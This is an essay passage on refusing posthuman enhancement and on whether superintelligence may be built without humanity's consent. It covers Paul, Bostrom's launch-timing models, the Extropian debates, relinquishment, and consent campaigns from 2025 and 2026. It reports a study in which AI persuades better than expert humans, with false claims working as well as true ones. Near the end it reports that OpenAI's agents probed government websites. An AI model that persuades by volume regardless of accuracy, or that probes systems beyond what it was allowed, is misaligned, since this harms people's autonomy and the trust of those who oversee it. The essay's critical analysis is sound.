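The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied this problem in ordinary human choices. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, begins with an offer from Dracula. He comes at midnight and gives you a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire, and you will never get another chance. You have toured the castles and talked to his followers, who all think the choice is easy, but you still don't know what it is like to be a vampire.

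Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in two ways, which *Familiar transformative experiences* (Randell, 2023) also sets out. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what it is like, which she could not have learned without having it. Tasting a durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, does this on a small scale. An experience is personally transformative if it also changes her central values and preferences. Paul thinks having a child can do both.

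Such experiences cause trouble for the usual account of rational choice, in which a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and weights it by its probability. The farmer can't assign a value to life as an upload if she has no idea what it is like. Even if she could, her values might change. Suppose she rates that life at −50, but the upload she would become would rate it at +90. The average is +20, but it is hard to see why she should give equal weight to the values of somebody who doesn't exist yet. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The farmer can answer that she does not.

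Paul's critics think people are less ignorant than she claims. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) replies to her argument about parenthood that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. For example, someone who has never eaten durian can find out how many people enjoy it. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* objects that Paul's strict definition bypasses the more interesting subject of how people can train themselves to imagine their lives going differently. Bostrom also thought people could learn about posthuman life from one another's experiences, works of imagination and careful small steps.

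These replies work better for new experiences than for new values. If a million uploads say they are glad they did it, the farmer learns that uploading makes people glad they uploaded. That does little to show that uploading is good by the farmer's current values, since Dracula's followers are also glad they were changed.

Paul's problem affects acceptance as much as refusal. If people can't validly refuse a life they can't imagine, even an enthusiast can't validly consent to becoming posthuman. Medicine has a more workable standard. A surgeon must explain the likely results of removing a leg, but a patient can refuse without knowing what living without it is like. If the patient gives no answer and is in no immediate danger, the surgeon does not operate.

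Many reasons for refusing also don't depend on what the new life would feel like. The farmer may have promised her husband that they would grow old together, or believe that her body belongs to God. She still needs accurate information about whether the treatment is reversible, how long she will live without it and whether she can change her mind later. Her life would be partly unfamiliar even if she refused, since nobody has lived as an unaugmented human among posthumans, but she would at least face it with her present values.

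In the FAQ, Bostrom wanted people to shape their lives according to their "informed wishes". He listed education, public debate, art and perhaps drugs or devices that improve thinking as ways to become better informed. Such drugs or devices can't be a requirement, because the farmer would then have to accept an enhancement before anyone would listen to her reasons for refusing one.

### Persuasion by a more capable mind

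In his paper on posthuman dignity, Bostrom argues that people keep their right to choose even if some of them choose badly, and that nobody should impose one answer about enhancement on everyone. He recommends education, encouragement and persuasion instead. That rule is reasonable when both sides are about equally good at arguing. A superintelligence that persuaded the farmer to upload would be following the rule, but it might leave her with little more choice than force would.

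The best evidence on how well current AI systems persuade people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

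| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

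In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Groups of persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell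 them apart.

None of this shows that an AI could talk the farmer into uploading. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, and the largest sum at stake was a pound. She would presumably be much harder to persuade on a question about her own mind. But these systems were far from superintelligent, and a superintelligence might know her life in detail and have years to talk to her.

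A decision can be a person's own even if someone persuaded her to make it. If a vet convinces a herder to vaccinate her herd, the decision is still hers, because an honest vet could not have made a good case for a useless vaccine. A useful test is whether the persuader could have got the opposite answer from her just as easily. If so, we can learn from her answer what the persuader wanted, but very little about her. Persuasion that works as well with false claims as with true ones does badly on this test. A refusal would also do badly if an AI opposed to enhancement had used that kind of persuasion to get it.

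Forbidding posthumans to talk to the farmer would protect her freedom but leave her ignorant of what they offer. A waiting period before any irreversible treatment might be better. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. So if the farmer said yes after one conversation, a year's wait might let much of the persuasion wear off. It might do less good if the AI talked to her every evening, since nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. She could also die during the wait if she were seriously ill.

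### One small change after another

Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989) describes a slower kind of persuasion. A woman who works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier meets a man who works with computers. The future he looks forward to doesn't appeal to her, but over a very long life she accepts one useful improvement after another until she is far beyond human. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, lists headbands, tiny medical machines, rejuvenation and immortality among the steps. Each one worries her until she tries it: "And then, it just didn't seem to matter." The publisher's description of the collection that includes the story, Stiegler (1990), presents technology as the "gentle seducer".

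It is hard to say at which step, if any, somebody overrode her refusal. Nobody forces her, and the early improvements are clearly good for her by her own standards. She may have changed her mind, as people are entitled to do. Forbidding the tenth improvement because she would once have disliked it would override what she wants now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that love can also change someone gradually. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee together doesn't transform anyone, but a series of such steps may leave a person with a different life. Few people would say that a man who ended up happily married this way had been wronged.

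But coffee leaves his judgement much as it was, and so does a treatment that only repairs an ageing body. A headband that changes how the woman thinks can alter her judgement. If her worry disappears after she puts it on, she may have learned that the worry was groundless, or the headband may have removed it. She could find out by taking the headband off for a while and seeing whether the worry returned. If anything overrode her refusal, it was the first change to her judgement that she could not undo to check in this way.

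Someone can also approve of every step in a series without approving of the whole series. Suppose the farmer takes twenty steps, each of which changes her values slightly and looks good to her when she takes it. Before the first step, she might still have been horrified by the final result. This is consistent, because her values changed with each step and nobody asked her about the last one at the start. A company that knew where the steps led, and offered them one at a time because she would have refused the whole series, would be manipulating her even if each step was harmless. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected anyone who accepted a slight increase in intelligence to end up rebuilding herself completely. Anyone who believes that should tell the farmer before offering her the first increase.

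She could protect herself by writing down the changes she never wants to make, as some patients write instructions for their medical care. That raises the question of whether her earlier self should be able to bind her later one. A modest answer is that the document should only delay her. Before she made one of the changes she had listed, somebody would read the document back to her and she would have to wait. She could still go ahead, but she would know she was doing something she had once ruled out.

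### Approval after the fact

Suppose somebody upgrades the farmer in her sleep. She wakes up with a perfect memory and a better understanding of mathematics than anyone alive. She still loves her son, is grateful for the change, and says she refused out of fear. This is the best case for a forced upgrade, because the only person who objected to it no longer does.

Bostrom supplies a theory that could support it, though he does not use the theory that way. According to the philosopher David Lewis, something is a value for a person if she would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Bostrom suggests that parts of posthuman life may already be values for us in this sense, even though we can't appreciate them yet. If so, the upgrade gave the farmer something that was already good for her, judged by the dispositions she had before it.

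Her gratitude is poor evidence for this because the upgrade produced it. Suppose a different surgeon had removed her love for her son, given her a passion for park benches and made her pleased with the result. She would thank that surgeon just as warmly. If later approval could justify the upgrade, it would justify this operation too. Surgeons would also have an incentive to ensure approval, which might be easier than making a good change. According to *L.A. Paul* (Ferriss, 2025), Paul is writing a book that deals partly with "fear of mental corruption", and the farmer has good reason to feel that fear.

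People sometimes thank a rescuer who dragged them out of a river against their will. The rescuer didn't alter their minds, so their gratitude is independent evidence that he did the right thing. Lewis's theory similarly depends on what the farmer herself would want if she had full knowledge, so if an upgrade also replaced her desires, we would learn about somebody else's values. Even if the upgrade was good for her, that wouldn't settle who was entitled to decide. Doctors generally accept a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when they are sure it would save her life.

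A temporary upgrade would provide better evidence. If the farmer volunteered to become posthuman for a week and then change back, she would judge the experience with her old mind. But that mind might be too small to hold what she had learned, and she might remember being happy without remembering why.

The posthuman might also refuse to go back. Sandberg's rule that nobody may force a person to change would then protect her, so sending her back would violate her morphological freedom. But letting her stay posthuman would break the promise that persuaded the farmer to try. The farmer would have to say beforehand whose answer should count. She might reasonably decline the trial because she didn't want to create somebody who would have to beg not to be turned back into her. Forcing the trial on the farmer wouldn't solve the problem, since it would need the same justification as forcing a permanent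 upgrade on her.

### Keeping the offer open

The farmer can refuse this year and accept next year, but once she accepts, she may not be able to go back. She therefore has a reason to wait, as long as the offer remains open. Bostrom argued in his paper on dignity that descendants who disliked their enhancements would have the technology to become less intelligent or shorten their lives. They probably would have it, but if the enhancements also changed what they wanted, they might never use it.

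If the offer lasted only a few moments, as Dracula's does, she would have to decide under pressure and with little information. She might accept only because she feared regretting a refusal. An open offer removes that fear. It also keeps her from becoming like the woman across the valley, who is unaugmented because nobody will give her the treatment.

However, a permanent offer can wear people down. Suppose an agent visits the village every year, and each villager who has refused so far has a 2% chance of accepting. After fifty years, leaving aside births and deaths, only about 146 of the 400 would still be refusing (0.98⁵⁰ is about 36%), even though nobody had threatened the others. A villager who wants to stay out has to refuse every time. It would be fairer to let the farmer stop the visits but still go to the clinic if she chose. She might also want the clinic to turn her away for several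 years, as some gamblers ask casinos to do. If she changed her mind during that time, she would have to wait out a period she had chosen herself.

No arrangement can keep the offer open for ever to someone who also refuses to stop ageing, because her last refusal becomes final when she dies. A clinic could scan her brain in case she would have changed her mind, but if she has refused to become an upload, it has no right to prepare one without asking her.

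While she lives, somebody has to maintain a treatment that works on an unaltered human brain, perhaps long after nearly everyone else has stopped needing it. Suppose this costs $100 million a year, which is $10 each for ten million people who are still undecided or refusing, but $250,000 each if only the farmer's village is left. A company that wanted to make a profit would then close the clinic.

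Sandberg's negative right does not require anyone to keep the option open for her. He thought that compassion might create a duty to help, but he did not make that duty part of the right. Bostrom's aim that everybody should, ideally, have the opportunity to become posthuman gives her a stronger claim, if the opportunity doesn't disappear the first time she declines it. Her neighbours could object that she has had her chance and that they shouldn't have to pay for another. But if she had to pay the $250,000 herself, only rich people could afford to change their minds, and everybody else would be under pressure to accept early. That would add to the economic pressure she already faces.

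Keeping the offer open also costs more than the treatment itself. If she accepts at eighty, after forty years of refusing, she will join people who have been advancing all that time. She will need teachers, protection and enough property to start a new life, and this help will probably become more expensive each year she waits. A society that promises to keep the offer open has to decide whether it is promising only the treatment or also the help she would need to live among posthumans.

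## Whether some people may refuse on behalf of everyone

If nobody can be fully insulated from a singularity, the farmer can be sure of escaping its effects only if it doesn't happen in her lifetime. Her last resort is therefore to veto it or delay it for a very long time. Either would also bind the neighbour who hopes that a superintelligence will cure him. In January 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about whether anyone was entitled to impose such a decision on others, under the subject line "Singularity: Just Say No!"

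### An Anti-Singularity Party

Chris Wolcomb, who took part in the thread, sorted informed opinion into four positions.

| | Wants it as soon as possible | Does not want it soon |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it inevitable | Hurry it along | Put it off for as long as possible |
| Thinks it avoidable | Make sure it happens, and soon | Prevent it altogether |

Wolcomb saw the singularity as a direct assault on his freedom, and imagined founding an "Anti-Singularity Party" to stop it. He expected the objection that his party would take away other people's freedom to build a seed AI. He answered that the builders would leave him to be absorbed or weeded out. He could see no difference between the two kinds of force, and proposed to "fight tyranny with tyranny."

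Sandberg replied that the four positions left out people like him, who did not think the singularity inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it. He thought the list treated a complicated historical process, comparable to the industrial revolution, as a single thing bound to arrive. People who studied possible futures and worked against the dangerous trends might change which future they got. Most of humanity in 1999 had no view either, since few people had heard of the singularity, so anyone who wants humanity's consent has to get an answer from them too.

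Sandberg partly agreed with Wolcomb's complaint but not with his remedy. He called it "notoriously tricky" to use force first to stop others from using it. He suggested that Wolcomb enhance himself until he could resist larger minds, and thought that if many people did this, absorbing them might become uneconomical. The farmer could not follow this advice without giving up what she was defending.

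Others on the list doubted that there was anything to decide. Billy Brown (1999) wrote that the factors behind a sudden singularity "are not under human control", because they depend on facts of nature such as how hard it is to increase intelligence. If those facts were unfavourable, the first AI past a certain threshold would rapidly become superintelligent, and people could only try to make sure it was sane. But a veto would apply to the decision to build the AI, which people still have to make, though nature may well determine how fast it improves afterwards.

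Yudkowsky replied to Wolcomb that a delay could be fatal. It would be ironic, he wrote, if Wolcomb held up the seed AI, "got smothered in goo", and missed a singularity that would have given him more pleasure than he could imagine. He meant grey goo, a mass of tiny self-copying machines that consumes the planet. In April Yudkowsky called the singularity "absolutely contingent", but he still held, as he had at the colloquium, that the only lasting alternative was a dead planet. If he was right, a veto couldn't preserve the farmer's village for ever.

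This argument for hurrying depended on dates. In a March 1999 message that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and superintelligence in 2020. If the weapon arrives first, every year of delay adds to the danger. But no such war came, and a veto in 1999 would have done far less harm than he feared. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases still give some reason to want a superintelligent protector, but they are a weaker reason to rush because those dangers have no predicted date.

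Yudkowsky has since moved close to Wolcomb's party. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

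Wolcomb moved the other way. By 19 January he was asking only that everybody take responsibility for how people built seed AIs. He also wanted as many people as possible to have nanotechnology, so that any malign group would face hundreds of benign competitors. That would have made a later veto much harder to enforce, because everyone who had the technology would have had to obey it.

### Relinquishment

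Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea of refusal to a much larger public with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could use the technologies without rare materials. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He was encouraged by the example of biological weapons, which the United States had renounced in 1969 and most countries later banned by treaty.

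The Biological Weapons Convention is a mixed precedent for a ban on superintelligence. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The world survived this because a hidden stock of anthrax does nothing until somebody uses it. A hidden superintelligence might act on its own, so a ban would have to stop every attempt to build one.

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that only a totalitarian government could enforce relinquishment on that scale. He argued that relinquishment would also deprive sick people of cures and drive the research underground, where the least scrupulous people would continue it. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up particular technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild. This might spare the farmer from grey goo, but it would not stop the singularity.

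The Extropy Institute's reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" and criticized Joy for not contacting the institute before alarming the public. If a ban can't work, the farmer gains little from a right to demand one. But being hard to stop doesn't give the builders a right to go ahead, any more than an unlocked door gives a burglar a right to enter.

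### The consent argument

James Hughes, the author of *Citizen Cyborg*, made a related complaint in an essay on transhumanist politics. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted and disputed in January 2002, Hughes wrote that extropians usually dismissed possible catastrophes as easy to remedy, or as acceptable risks in view of the rewards. A risk is acceptable to somebody in particular, and the extropians were a few hundred people talking about a risk to six billion. Wolcomb's objection can be stated as an argument with three premises:

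1. The transition puts everyone at grave risk.
2. No one can leave.
3. Nobody may impose a grave risk on people who cannot leave unless they consent.

If all three are true, nobody may start the transition without the consent of everyone alive.

Even a small chance of extinction is a grave risk. If the chance were 1%, launching a superintelligence would kill an expected 80 million of today's eight billion people. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion can reject the premise, but few writers who take superintelligence seriously put it that low. Physicists weighed a risk of this kind before the first nuclear test in 1945. Without asking the public, they considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. The physicist Arthur Compton would have called off the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, according to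 the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959.

Den Otter challenged the premise that no one can leave. He proposed a spacecraft that could carry people to safety and sustain them for at least ten years, perhaps by settling Mars. Yudkowsky answered, "We're all in this together." He thought there was effectively no chance that a singularity would preserve some people and kill others, since anyone who came through with their self intact would not kill the rest. That reason is doubtful, as den Otter's own plans for getting ahead suggest. But a superintelligence could build faster spacecraft, so escaping in one would offer little protection.

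Even a safe refuge on Mars would not give the farmer a fair way out, because she would have to leave her cows and village behind. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

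Objectors would also need to act early. In August 1999 Yudkowsky described a route to the singularity in which "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". Nobody could ask for consent during such a transition, so the builders would need to get it before switching on the machine.

The premise about consent is the hardest to defend. People constantly impose small risks of death on one another without asking. A driver endangers pedestrians, and an airline endangers everybody under its flight path. A rule that required each person's permission would forbid driving and flying. The premise can be defended only if it is limited to very large risks, or to risks that the people exposed had no part in authorising. Pedestrians, by contrast, can vote on speed limits, and most of them benefit from roads.

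It isn't clear whose consent would count. About 2.4 billion people are under eighteen. Their parents could answer for them, but the children might want something different. People not yet born will also live with the result, and the decision will partly determine who is born.

Even adults alone would almost certainly never agree unanimously. If only one person in a billion objected, eight billion people would include eight objectors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.03% (*e*⁻⁸). A rule requiring unanimous consent would therefore amount to a permanent ban. Nobody would have to vote for the ban, because the rule makes inaction the default.

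The neighbour who is counting on a cure can object to that default, since he never agreed to a world without a superintelligence. He might argue that if people may not be exposed to a grave risk without their consent, then the farmer may not leave him exposed to his disease by blocking it. Applied to both of them, the premise forbids both building a superintelligence and stopping one from being built.

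The farmer can reply that she did not give her neighbour his disease. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a driver hurrying to save five people may not run over one person trapped on the road, even if more people die because he stops. By the same reasoning, the neighbour's need does not entitle a company to gamble with the farmer's life. This is a good reply if she, like the person on the road, has nothing to gain. But Bostrom's case for going ahead depends on her having something to gain, since she is ageing too and a superintelligence that saved the neighbour could probably save her.

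### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom's FAQ of 2003 counted 150,000 deaths a day, about a million a week. His 2026 paper gives 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If deaths fell evenly on the world's population, the farmer's village would have about three a year. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with human-friendly goals to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it would allow most of these deaths to continue.

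Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building a superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics often use.

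He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence at once and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit falls to 33%.

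In practice the builders could wait while researchers made the machine safer. Bostrom's next model weighs the risk removed in each year of waiting against the people who die in that year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The best delay is

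*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no delay, if the formula gives a negative number. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. About 580 million people would die in that time at the present rate.

The formula also implies that launching becomes worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk was. The last column of this table gives this risk level. The delays come from the version of the paper posted on LessWrong.

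| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk low enough to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. At 1% progress a year, the calculation favours launching immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

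Some of these results change a good deal under other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. When Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to risk the years they have for a chance of many more, the best delay becomes 4.4 years.

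Bostrom's most detailed models assume that researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In one of them, the system is ready today, and its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 95%. Tests that reveal danger could justify a longer wait. But he would hurry to build the system before pausing, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would otherwise be ten years away, and the risk starts at 20%, the best launch date in a similar model is 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

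Delay also harms some people far more than others. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off would make the launch date earlier. This table applies his simple formula to individuals, again assuming a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Years a person can expect to live | Best delay for that person | Chance of surviving a 9.4-year delay |
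|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 15% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 63% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 79% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 86% |

If the neighbour has five years to live, he will probably die during the delay that is best on average. A healthy young person would want a longer delay. The farmer and the neighbour disagree about values, but a veto also moves risk from people who have time to wait onto people who do not.

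Binder (2021) examined a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The paper also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A company's ageing founder might therefore want to launch AGI sooner than the public should allow.

### Surgery without a signature

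Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to surgery but leaves out the patient's consent. When the paper appeared on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that its analysis ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, or one they can understand. The operation Bostrom describes would also be performed on all eight billion people at once, so it could not be limited to those who consent.

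In the general form of Bostrom's first model, a launch is worthwhile if *x* is less than 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/*q*₁*m*₀, where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after it. If the farmer refuses all treatment for ageing and likes her life as it is, her death rate and quality of life stay the same. The limit is then zero, so she should accept no risk. If a superintelligence made the world safer and cut her yearly risk of death by a tenth, she could rationally accept a risk of up to 10%, which is still far less than 97%.

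An average can obscure what happens to people who refuse. Suppose nine people in ten refused the treatment and kept their remaining 40 years, while the tenth lived 1,400. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk of death below 77%. Nine-tenths of humanity would face a high chance of death for the sake of centuries that only the others wanted. A good expected result is not a substitute for the consent of the people whose lives are at stake.

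Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He told his critics that he would not endorse this standpoint as the whole truth, but wanted to work out what it implies as one part of a more complex view. One critic answered that people alive today care about humanity's future, so leaving that future out misrepresents their interests too.

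Readers easily miss such qualifications. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for going faster. The Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it", although the line below the heading mentions a possible pause near the end. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, also read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing. He calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is old enough for a long delay to be a real danger to him.

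Other readers disputed the model's list of possible outcomes. One pointed out that it includes long life and death but nothing worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. If such an outcome is possible, a patient might sensibly refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life.

Another reader asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology would conquer ageing within a few decades. He had tested what would happen if death rates fell without superintelligence, and agreed that longevity medicine would justify a later launch. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence with the same risk of dying in the meantime as people now face in less than ten years.

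This suggests that objectors owe something to the people they would keep waiting. If the farmer asks the neighbour to accept a delay, she ought to support the research most likely to keep him alive through it. She might also help to pay for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is at least a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough for revival, though few people want them. Both offers would make the delay less one-sided, though neither guarantees that the neighbour will live, and he could fairly reject both.

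### How a pause could go wrong

A veto must also work in practice. Bostrom compares three ways of pausing. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead for extra safety work. That pause needs no new authority, but it ends when a competitor catches up, so it would give the farmer months at most. A single government could impose a moratorium, but if it exempted military projects, research might move into secret programmes with less oversight. The third way, an international prohibition, is the only one that comes close to a veto.

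A worldwide ban could fail if signatories cheated, or if chips and algorithms kept improving until someone could build a dangerous system on a home computer. Bostrom worries that a ban could also be too strong, because the apparatus needed to enforce it might push the world towards totalitarian rule, and a temporary ban might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good reason to wait a few more decades.

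The farmer would welcome a permanent ban, though perhaps not its inspectors. The neighbour would have more to fear from a permanent ban than from a pause with a fixed end and a stated purpose, because he could at least hope to outlive the pause.

### Public consent in 2025 and 2026

Recent campaigns have mostly asked for something weaker than unanimous consent. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

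The condition about the public makes refusal the default without giving each person a veto. Even if every expert thought the machine safe, its builders would still have to persuade people to want it. But the statement doesn't define "strong" public support. If it meant the support of 80% of humanity, 1.6 billion people, including the farmer, could object and the project could still go ahead.

In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who want to wait and people who want to refuse for ever, and the neighbour might be among them if he thought the proof would come in time. American adults also make up only about one in thirty of the people who would be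 exposed. So although the survey is good evidence that the American public has not agreed to fast, unregulated development, it does not establish that humanity has chosen a veto.

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began to ask for a slower pace. An employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Independent evaluators could tell the public much more about the risk, which people need to know before they can consent to it, but none of the three steps lets the public refuse.

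The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This resembles the first of Bostrom's three pauses, in which the company decides both when to stop and when to start again. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but a company that signed it can still build a superintelligence without asking the farmer or her neighbour. The Associated Press also reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.
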